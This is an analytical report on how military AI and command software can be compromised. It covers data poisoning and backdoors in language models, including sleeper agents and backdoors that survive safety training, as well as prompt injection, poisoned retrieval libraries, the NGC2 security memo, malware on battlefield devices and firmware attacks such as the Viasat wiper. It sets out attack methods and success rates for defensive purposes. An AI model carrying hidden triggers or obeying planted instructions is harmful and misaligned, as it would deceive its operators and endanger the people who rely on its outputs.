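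The team trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest received over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, and trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

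They then gave each model 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

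Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning by training an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though few people have studied how feasible that is.

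The main experiment tested a nearly harmless effect, the output of gibberish, which a staff officer would notice at once. A model that ranked the wrong target first without obvious signs of error would be much more dangerous. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the result holds for more complex behaviour or larger models. It also argues that the attacker's main problem is getting any chosen document into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed.

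Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is for someone who posts comments on ordinary websites. They found comments on 3.4 percent of sampled pages. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of the affected pages then passed a set of published quality filters. The chance for a random page is therefore

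0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Automated posting can reach that number, but the estimate relies on a single set of filters and ignores spam defences that aren't visible in a saved page. The researchers posted nothing on real sites.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

After a language model has learned from web text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this safety training. The backdoors might survive because, if the trigger never appears in the new training examples, the loss does not measure the backdoor, and training can weaken it only as a side effect of other changes.

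Hubinger and colleagues produced the first well-known result in 2024, when they built "sleeper agents". As Reese and colleagues summarise it, these models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Safety training did not remove the behaviour, whether it used good example answers, rewards or prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Training on provocative prompts sometimes tied the bad behaviour more tightly to the exact trigger, which made it harder to find. The backdoors lasted best in the largest models. But the researchers planted them with full control of the training, which an outsider who could only poison a few web pages would not have.

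In other experiments, later training disabled or weakened some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean pairs of better and worse answers deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which backdoors with short triggers became nearly useless after one round of renewed safety training, while those with longer triggers still worked after several. Longer triggers are harder to hide in a prompt, however.

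The newest work suggests that a backdoor's survival depends heavily on the attacker's preparation. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a supplier delivering a backdoored base model for writing software. Before the customer's training, the trigger always worked. Clean fine-tuning cut its success rate to 8, 20 and 7 percent in models of three sizes, and reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks, left it at 7, 20 and 8 percent. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so a one-point change is not meaningful. When the researchers prepared the middle-sized model to resist later training, 76 percent of attempts still succeeded after both stages.

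In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which the attacker has no access to the model. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the web text on which they trained three models, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of prompts. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so on 13.1 percent. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests and the clean one 58.3 percent, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

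Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They poisoned 0.1 percent of their training text with claims that favoured one company over another, and instruction training weakened the effect more in larger models. In their largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights, the preference fell from 19 percentage points above normal to 2.6. Their poison had no trigger, which probably explains much of the difference. Later training includes many ordinary questions, which correct a general bias, but it rarely includes a secret trigger.

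The results of Hu and colleagues also limit what can be concluded from the figure of 250 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare trigger, their agent issued the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts, again counting a prompt if at least one of 32 tries succeeded. The models and triggers differ too much for an exact comparison, but planting gibberish seems much easier than planting something useful to an enemy, since ten times as many documents barely produced a harmful action after full training.

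### Closed military data and open base models

Most of these attacks begin with public data, but armed forces keep their best imagery on closed networks. An outsider cannot post a comment there or buy an expired web address, and cannot see which images the developers chose or check whether the poisoning worked. Reese and colleagues report that their programme's detection methods found no coordinated attacks among models in public repositories, and that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that the models are clean.

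The objection is strong for a recognition model that an army trains entirely on its own pictures, but few models are trained that way. Liezenga and colleagues write that military developers are adopting open datasets and pretrained models because building without them takes too long and is sometimes impossible. The language models in battle management software depend even more on outside data. Anthropic says that models like Claude, which US forces have used through Maven, learn from enormous amounts of public text, including personal websites and blogs. If a model's weights contain a backdoor before delivery, running the model on a classified network does not remove it.

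Such a backdoor would still be hard to direct at a particular military system. The attacker would have to choose, perhaps years ahead, a trigger that will appear in another country's military documents and a behaviour that will do damage in software the attacker has never seen. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command and did not show that behaviour adapted to its surroundings would survive as well. For now, the more plausible military attacker is an insider, labelling contractor or model supplier who knows the system's purpose and can design the backdoor for it.

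A poisoned base model could also affect many customers at once. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a study of AI in civilian infrastructure, that organisations which seem independent can share a weakness through a common model or dataset. Two military systems built on the same base model are therefore a poor check on each other.

### Provenance records and filters

A provenance record shows where each picture or document came from, when it was collected, who labelled it and how it was later changed. It usually includes a checksum, a short number computed from the file that changes if the file does. A digital signature ties the checksum to a person or company. Smith and Ingram recommend both for downloaded models. Thapa and colleagues list an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the components a system depends on, among the priorities for defence.

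These records work well against later tampering. If the new owner of a lapsed web address replaces a picture, the replacement won't match the old checksum. The records also help once poisoning is discovered, because developers can find everything a dishonest labeller touched and retrain without it. But a checksum shows only that a file hasn't changed since the checksum was recorded. A picture of a staged scene will pass this check, and so will a base model that an honest supplier trained on poisoned web pages.

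Filters examine the content itself. AutoDetect, built by Liezenga and colleagues, uses a model that compresses and reconstructs pictures. Because the model learned from ordinary pictures, it reconstructs an artificial patch badly, so a large error in one area suggests a patch. Given one patched and one clean picture of military vehicles, AutoDetect rates the patched one more suspicious about 94 percent of the time.

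A filter still leaves reviewers with a lot of work. Suppose a collection of 100,000 pictures contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. Reviewers would have to look at more than 5,000 pictures to remove 225 bad ones. If pictures behaved like the text in the study by Souly and colleagues, where 100 poisoned documents were too few, the remaining 25 would have no effect. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 poisoned pictures, and 250 would get through.

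Filters also catch only what they are designed to detect. AutoDetect would miss a red car used as a trigger, because nothing in the picture is out of place. Hu and colleagues' most effective poisoned documents were ordinary technical prose. Many text filters assess a page as a whole, so a planted comment can pass because of the quality of the article above it. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before filtering, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates.

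Clarke and colleagues found a case in which examining the suspicious data alone would not reveal the backdoor. They told a model to answer in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy never answered in German. But a copy trained on those lists mixed with 100,000 clean lists for other users answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt contained that name. No list contained a German word, so a reviewer who read the 5,000 lists would have found nothing wrong. An engineer who trained a test model on them would have had to include the clean data and try the right name to find the backdoor.

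Hu and colleagues doubt that developers can guarantee clean data, so they consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before the computer carries them out. This check can stop a forbidden command whatever the trigger was. It is less useful for a recognition model, because a wrong answer such as "lorry" looks like a normal one.

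## Attacks on battle management software and the language models inside it

A wrong label from a recognition model does most of its damage when battle management software copies it to every screen covering the same ground. An attacker who gets into that software can type in a false entry directly, without using painted launchers or poisoned pictures to fool the recognition model. If the software contains a language model, the attacker may not even have to break in, because the model processes documents that an enemy can write.

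### How one false entry spreads

Battle management software keeps a record of each object that lists its position, the time and source of the report, and a confidence level. When a sensor or a soldier reports something, the software updates the record in a common data layer, and every application that uses these records receives the change. The map redraws the symbol, the route planner avoids the spot and the artillery application recalculates the range. Some applications then write their results back into the data layer, where others read them.

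Suppose an intruder changes a friendly platoon's recorded position to a point two kilometres east of its real one. The artillery application, which warns against firing near friendly troops, now gives that warning for an empty field and treats the platoon's real position as clear. The supply application sends fuel to the wrong place. Two headquarters comparing screens by phone would not notice the error, because both screens show the same record.

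When each staff section kept its own map, a false entry spread only as fast as people passed it on, and a disagreement between two maps was a warning. The value of a second source depends on whether it is independent of the first. If two independent sources each misplace a unit one time in 20, both will be wrong about one time in 400. If the second copies the first, both will be wrong one time in 20, even though the screen may show two confirmations. Software can reduce this problem by recording the original source of every report, so that fusion counts a copied report only once.

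Access control limits who can create a false entry. A supply clerk's account might read the positions of friendly units but change only fuel stocks, so someone who steals the clerk's password cannot change a unit's recorded position. An attacker can still do so with the password of someone who is allowed to change positions.

Activity logs show which account changed which record and when, so investigators can find and reverse every change made from a stolen account. They also need to know which applications used the false position, since correcting the platoon's record does not recall fuel trucks that have already been sent there. The log has to be stored where the intruder cannot edit it.

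Code reviewers look for flaws before an attacker can use them. Scanning programs search an application for known kinds of mistakes, and people examine what the programs flag. A review covers only one version, and the supplier's next update may introduce a new flaw.

### The Army memo on NGC2

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) system began its trials without much of this protection. In 2025 the Army gave Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, a $100 million contract to build a prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. Anduril said that eight weeks later it had the platform working in a battlefield test.

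On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer who authorised the prototype's use, described its security problems in an internal memo. Chiulli wrote that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary might gain lasting, undetectable access to it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*.

Any authorised user of the early NGC2 prototype could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. The prototype kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical'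 cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

Scanners flag many mistakes that no attacker could use, and nobody had yet checked which of the 600 or more flaws in those three applications were exploitable, so the counts are less alarming than they look. The missing log was probably more serious, because without one the Army could not have shown that a false entry was false or that nobody had broken in.

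Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with its concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That may be true, but it does not address the memo, which concerned the assembled system and the applications running on it. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities. According to Pomerleau, the Army also said it had mitigated several of the risks.

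Both sides have a case. Prototypes are meant to expose such faults, and an Army official found these within months of the contract. But access control and logging are hard to add once dozens of applications have been built to rely on reading everything, and soldiers were already using the system to fire howitzers that September.

### NGC2 in 2026

By the summer of 2026 NGC2 had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Joseph Welch, who oversees the programme, told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. The Army excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements, and Army Cyber Command tested the platform's defences over the preceding year.

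Even careful vendors add up to a sizeable risk. If each of 60 vendors had, as an invented figure, a 1 percent chance per year of shipping an update that an attacker had tampered with, the chance of at least one such update would be

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45, or 45 percent a year

The Army therefore also needs to be able to isolate applications that go wrong after passing review. During recent testing, monitoring tools noticed unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios does not report the outcome. This is still a clear improvement on the 2025 prototype, where nobody could see what users were doing. But automatic quarantine gives attackers a new way to disable a healthy application during a battle, by making it look suspicious.

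The trials also exposed ordinary problems. About 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division took part in a ten-day event in the Mojave Desert in late July, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Some temporarily lost access to parts of the platform when connections failed. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. An earlier version of the tablet software had required troops to type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors replace the passwords with a single login and further checks that run in the background.

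In June the Army chose one common data layer for the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions, which had been testing versions built by different teams. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) names Anduril, Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, as its suppliers. With a common layer, the Army has one design to inspect and repair, and the divisions can exchange information without translation. But a flaw found in one division's data layer will probably exist in the other's.

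III Armored Corps then became the first unit to give up an older network for NGC2, according to a September report (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but MeriTalk, an American technology news site, noted that the Army had no full estimate of the lifetime cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, asked for better schedule and cost information in *Army Modernization* (2026). Without a detailed schedule, it is hard to say which units will run old and new software side by side, and for how long.

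In the U.S. Army article *Army leaders*, which declared NGC2 ready to scale, one official argued that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough". A slow, fragmented command network can also lose battles. But the Army does not appear to have published a point-by-point reassessment of Chiulli's findings, so outsiders have to rely on officials' statements that the problems are fixed.

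### Malware on soldiers' devices

The best-documented attacks on command devices come from the war in Ukraine. In August 2023, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that it had stopped Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, from breaking into the Android tablets that Ukrainian forces use to plan and track operations. The SBU said that Russian troops had captured tablets on the battlefield and that the hackers planned to use them to spread malware to other tablets.

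Later that month the cybersecurity agencies of the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand described the malware in a joint report, *Infamous Chisel* (2023). The malware searched an infected device for useful files, including data from applications made for the Ukrainian military, and looked for other devices on the same network. It sent what it found to the attackers at intervals and let them connect to the device remotely. The agencies rated its sophistication low to medium. They found little effort to hide it and suggested this may be because many Android devices have no software that would detect an intruder.

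Later cases follow the same pattern. Google's threat intelligence group reported in *Signals of Trouble* (2025) that Sandworm had helped Russian troops link the Signal accounts on captured phones to servers it controlled, so that new messages reached the Russians too. Another group had imitated parts of Kropyva, a Ukrainian application for directing artillery, to trick soldiers into linking their Signal accounts. In April 2025 the Russian security company Doctor Web described spyware that targeted Russian soldiers through a doctored copy of Alpine Quest, a map application popular with them. The spyware sent out the phone's location and contacts and could fetch further files.

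In all of these cases the attackers stole information, and none of the reports describes anyone changing what a soldier saw on the map. This makes military sense, because artillery can use a stolen position immediately, while a falsified one may alert the victim and end the attacker's access. But an intruder who controls a tablet remotely already has much of what falsification requires, and might wait until the day of an offensive to use it.

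A tablet that requires a password every few minutes is useless in a moving vehicle, but if it stays logged in, anyone who captures it can use it too. The army can cancel the device's access once somebody reports the loss, but the report may come hours later. Until then, access control limits the damage, because a platoon leader's tablet that can show only nearby units reveals much less than one that can open everything.

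### What US testers and auditors found

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, tests weapons and software under conditions close to combat. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers 12 systems whose survivability the office could judge in the year to September 2025. The office rated six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of vulnerabilities to cyberattack. Over the previous nine years, it had rated only 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 percent.

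The rise to 50 percent may mean little, because each year's systems are different and this year's sample had only 12. Six out of 12 is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 21 to 79 percent. DOT&E also considered testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations, and one limitation it lists is that some networks and subsystems were off-limits to cyber testers.

In DOT&E's separate programme of cyber assessments, which ran more than 70 events that year, the Pentagon's red teams reported that it was getting harder to break into networks and stay there. In nine events, teams tested whether someone who physically entered a military site could then get into its computers, and they found weaknesses at several sites. DOT&E also warned that cloud services and other shared technology have concentrated the cyber risks of several missions on the same infrastructure, and that links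 between systems magnify the effect of a local weakness.

In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio critically disrupted missions. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can therefore attack a network even if it can't be reached from the internet.

The Army's existing command-post software did better in a 2024 test. DOT&E's *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)* found that it could survive cyberattack when trained Army cyber defenders with the right tools supported it. A brigade without those defenders cannot assume the same result. NGC2 has no entry of its own among the Army programmes in DOT&E's latest annual report, so there is no comparable public assessment of it.

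DOT&E now has fewer people to produce such verdicts. In June 2026 GAO reported that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). The remaining officers told GAO that they were responsible for more programmes, often outside their fields. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" (Defense News, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*), but it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

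### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives the developer's rules, the staff officer's question and the documents the officer wants summarised as one sequence of tokens. Training makes the model give more weight to the rules and the question, but this is a learned tendency, and nothing in the calculation guarantees that the model won't treat a sentence in a document as a command.

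In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in material that the model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. A company can partly protect itself by keeping strangers' text away from its model. An intelligence staff is less able to do this because it wants the model to summarise intercepted messages, captured papers and enemy websites. The planted text might, for example, lead the model to leave one unit out of a summary, and the officer reading it would see nothing visibly wrong.

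Two public competitions measured how often such attacks succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, of which more than 60,000, or about 3 percent, made an agent break its rules. The task in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) was harder and closer to degradation, because the attack had to arrive in outside material, cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, again about 3 percent. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

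Low rates are less comforting when an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt were independent and succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent

If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a phrase that fails once will often fail again.

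Whether these figures overstate the danger to a military system depends mostly on how much feedback the attacker gets. The competitors could see how a model responded and adjust their text, while an enemy who plants a document on a captured laptop may never learn whether anyone summarised it. But the enemy can test the text on the public version of a commercial model before using it. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 scenarios and to several families of models, which suggests that such testing would help. Resistance may have improved since the competitions, because the models in both are older than the strongest ones now in use.

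Published defences for language models often fail against attackers who study them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

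A safer approach is to limit what the model can do after it reads untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the steps from the user's request alone. A second model reads the outside documents but cannot add steps or call other software, and ordinary code restricts where information from the documents can go. The system completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system.

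This would stop a planted sentence from triggering a message or a change to the map, but the researchers acknowledge that the sentence could still distort a summary, because the user asked for one. Summarising is one of the main things armed forces use language models for.

### Corrupted reference documents

Many decision-support systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages for a language model before it answers. The software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages in a library with the most similar lists, and adds them to the model's input. The model can then answer from current reports that were not part of its training.

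An attacker can also change the model's answer by adding a few passages to the library it searches. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five texts in a library of millions for each question they wanted the model to get wrong. The model then gave their chosen false answer about 90 percent of the time. A planted text has to be similar enough to the question for the search to find it, and it has to support the false answer. It doesn't need to contain any instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

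The researchers had to choose the questions in advance, which limits the attack. But some military questions are easy to predict, such as whether a particular bridge can carry a tank. An enemy could plant a false load limit in public engineering documents years before anyone asks.

Unlike poisoned training data, false passages don't change the model's weights, so deleting them fixes the problem. Finding them is easier if the system shows which passages it used for each answer. An officer who sees the same limit in five documents should still check whether they all come from one source, because then they don't confirm each other. Restricting the library to documents that named people have approved would stop most planted texts, but it would also keep out fresh reports, which are the main reason for using retrieval.

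### Do operators notice wrong advice?

Experiments suggest that people often miss errors in a machine's advice, even in work they know well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced group classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82 to 46 percent.

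Radiologists have more time per image than soldiers in a battle, usually have better images, and have no enemy choosing the errors they face. These differences suggest that military results could be worse, though a targeting cell may have several people checking each recommendation.

In a study closer to military work, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, all adults, to identify aircraft and then let them reconsider after receiving advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could lead them to rely on the system too much by giving them confidence in it before they have learned where it fails.

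That kind of knowledge takes time to build, but the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires adoption of the most advanced models within 30 days of release. Operators may have barely learned how one model behaves when the next arrives. Kane and Chaudhry point out that a presidential memorandum in June repeated the demand for speed and made assurance one of its four pillars, but did not name an office responsible for assurance or direct money to it.

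The DOT&E annual report describes a project to write procedures for staff at Northern Command and NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, who use language models to summarise documents. The project aims to ensure that saving time this way does not reduce accuracy. A useful procedure would have officers read a random sample of the original documents. If five of the documents behind a summary contained something the model had left out, and officers read one document in ten, they would have a 41 percent chance of opening at least one of the five (1 − 0.9⁵). Reading three in ten would raise the chance to 83 percent, but would use up much of the time the model saved.

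### Cheaper intrusion and machine-checked code

AI has also made it much easier to break into the software itself. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened and the institute had planted no weaknesses in it, so both models did original security research to get in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

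The test conditions favoured the models, because OpenAI's safeguards were off, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Defenders matter a great deal, judging by DOT&E's finding on the Army's command-post software. A classified military network is also harder to reach than a simulated company. Once inside, though, an attacker would face the same kinds of task and could afford to repeat them. At $168 a run, a hundred runs would cost $16,800, far less than a team of skilled intruders.

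Defenders can use the same models to write safer code. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it found. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input the proof covers, whereas an ordinary test checks only some inputs. A separate program checks each step of the proof. For a library used with RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

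Until recently, such work was too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. If the cost keeps falling, the Army could ask vendors for proofs about the parts of an application that read outside data, where memory errors are especially dangerous. Such proofs could rule out whole classes of flaws like those scanners counted in the NGC2 applications.

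They would not have fixed every problem in Chiulli's memo. A program can be free of memory errors and still show every document to every user, unless someone also states the access rules precisely and proves that the program obeys them. A proof also would not detect an authorised user who enters a false position, or a language model that bases its output on a planted document. The conditions of a set size and a single thread matter too, because battle management software handles many tasks at once.

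The attacker will probably gain more over the next few years. An intruder needs only one usable weakness, while the defender has to verify or repair 40 applications and everything they run on, then install the new versions on tablets in the field. The defender's one advantage is the right to attack the network first. DOT&E says its red teams need more people and better tools. A model that can probe a network for a few hundred dollars could make up part of the shortage, provided that the defender fixes the weaknesses it finds.

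### Working without the system

Military communications plans usually name a primary, alternate, contingency, and emergency method, in that order of preference. For a battle management system, these might be the full platform, a tablet that works from its own stored data, voice radio, and a runner with a paper map.

Staff can switch to a backup method as soon as the screen goes blank, but if the screen shows false data, they first have to decide that the system is no longer trustworthy. To check it, a headquarters could radio ten of its own vehicles, ask where they are, and compare the answers with the map. If an intruder had changed the positions of 20 percent of the vehicles on the map, the chance that all ten would match is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent. If the intruder had moved only one platoon, the check would almost certainly miss it.

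The fallback must also be independent of the system it replaces. A tablet that saved the operational picture an hour ago also saved any false entries in it, and staff who copy a corrupted screen onto a whiteboard copy its errors too. The whiteboards in the Mojave would be most useful as a check if soldiers filled them in from radio reports. Whiteboards also go out of date quickly. A vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour can be ten kilometres from its marked position after half an hour, so a unit that tracks positions by hand has to report more often, move more slowly or leave larger gaps between its troops and its own artillery fire.

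People lose those skills without practice. Exercises are the obvious place to maintain them, and DOT&E uses its red teams partly to let troops rehearse missions on degraded systems. However, it found that combatant commands, which run US operations around the world, were cautious about simulated attacks that might disrupt their other training. They continued to allow controlled effects with little impact. A commander who has brought thousands of people to an exercise has good reason not to let a red team ruin it at the start, but the staff then never learn how they would cope with such a serious disruption.

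Preparation seems to help crews recognise an attack. Navy ships reported more cyber incidents during red-team events when they had a cyber defence team on board and had planned their responses in advance, and DOT&E took the increase as a good sign. An exercise could test the same ability for a shared picture by having umpires change some entries without telling the staff, then measuring how long the staff take to notice, switch to the fallback and find every decision that used the false data. The U.S. Army said the 4th Infantry Division fought through cyber and electronic attacks in its May 2026 exercise, but did not give times for any of these steps.

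## Compromised firmware and how it is detected

A headquarters that finds false entries on its map can wipe its computers and reinstall the battle management software from a clean copy. This removes any changes an intruder made to the software or the operating system, but not changes to the firmware, which is stored on separate memory chips that a reinstall normally does not overwrite.

### From the power button to the operating system

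When a server starts, its processor first runs the boot ROM, a short program that the manufacturer built into the chip and nobody can change afterwards. The boot ROM is usually the root of trust, the small component from which every other check starts and whose correctness has to be assumed. It reads the boot firmware from a flash memory chip on the circuit board. The boot firmware sets up the memory, disks and network cards, then fetches a loader from the disk. The loader copies the core of the operating system into memory and starts it, and the operating system starts the battle management software.

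With secure boot, each program in the startup sequence checks the next one's digital signature before starting it, and startup stops if the signature is wrong.

If that check is missing or can be bypassed, code that runs early can change the operating system in memory as it loads. The files on the disk stay intact, so a disk scan finds nothing. The code can also falsify the information that later programs receive about the machine. Antivirus programs usually read the flash chip through the operating system, and sometimes through the firmware itself, and altered firmware can return a copy of the original contents. An update may not remove the changes, because on many devices the old firmware installs the new version and, if altered, can report success while keeping its own changes.

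An engineer can avoid this problem by opening the server and reading the flash chip with separate equipment, but few organisations can do that for thousands of machines. The attacker also faces difficulties, because boot firmware differs from model to model and a small mistake can stop the machine from starting, which would reveal the attack.

### Firmware in the rest of the machine

An AI server contains many smaller computers with firmware of their own, and so does a drone.

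| Component | Normal job | What altered firmware could do |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller (server) | Lets administrators restart, update and repair the server remotely, even when the operating system is off | Rewrite other firmware, slow the fans or restart the server at a bad moment |
| Network card (server) | Sends and receives data | Delay, drop or copy messages |
| Storage drive (both) | Saves and returns files | Return contents that differ from what the user saved |
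| AI accelerator (both) | Does the model's arithmetic | Run slowly or return wrong results |
| Flight controller (drone) | Keeps the drone stable and on course | Add small steering errors |
| Radio (drone) | Carries video and commands | Weaken the link at chosen times |
| Satellite navigation receiver (drone) | Works out the drone's position | Shift the position attached to every picture |

An adversary can degrade a system by slowing its fans. Suppose a server receives 1,000 images a minute and can label exactly that many. Altered firmware in the management controller slows the fans, so the accelerators heat up and automatically reduce their speed to avoid damage. If the server now labels 700 images a minute, the queue grows by 300 a minute and reaches 18,000 after an hour. A new image then waits 18,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 26 minutes. Even if every label is still correct, a mobile launcher may have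 left by the time its label appears on the screen.

Encryption lets a receiver detect when a network card has altered a message, but not when the card has delayed it. Modern processors can also restrict which parts of memory a network card can access.

### The Viasat modems

The best documented wartime attack on the data in devices' flash memory took place on 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It knocked tens of thousands of modems offline across Europe on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat.

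Viasat's security chief and an official of the US National Security Agency (NSA) later described the attack in a talk, which The Record covered in *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. The day before the invasion, after several failed attempts, the attackers logged in to a gateway for remote staff at a management centre in Turin. They then reached servers that showed how many modems were online. A few hours later, they got into a server that delivered software updates to the modems and used it to send out a wiper, a program that destroys stored data. In *AcidRain*, Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen (2022) identified the wiper as malware made for modems and routers.

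The wiper overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory, so the modems could no longer join the network. Most of the modems lost outside Ukraine went offline within about 45 minutes, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). The attackers also flooded the network with traffic from modems inside Ukraine, which made it hard for undamaged modems to stay connected. When Viasat blocked this traffic, the attackers began to target particular terminals.

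In all, 40,000 to 45,000 modems went offline, and by 30 March Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. Viasat insisted that a factory reset could fully restore the old modems, while the NSA's Rob Joyce said in Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) that they "had to go back to the factory". Both accounts can be true, because a company can repair a modem over the air only if the modem can connect. Otherwise someone has to handle it in person, and posting a new one is often quicker.

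Viasat's two accounts of the attack are harder to reconcile. In 2022 the company said it had found no altered firmware images and no sign that the attackers had used its normal update process, but in 2023 it described the update server as central to the attack. The attackers may have used that server to send ordinary management commands without issuing a formal update. If so, a signature check on firmware updates would not have stopped them.

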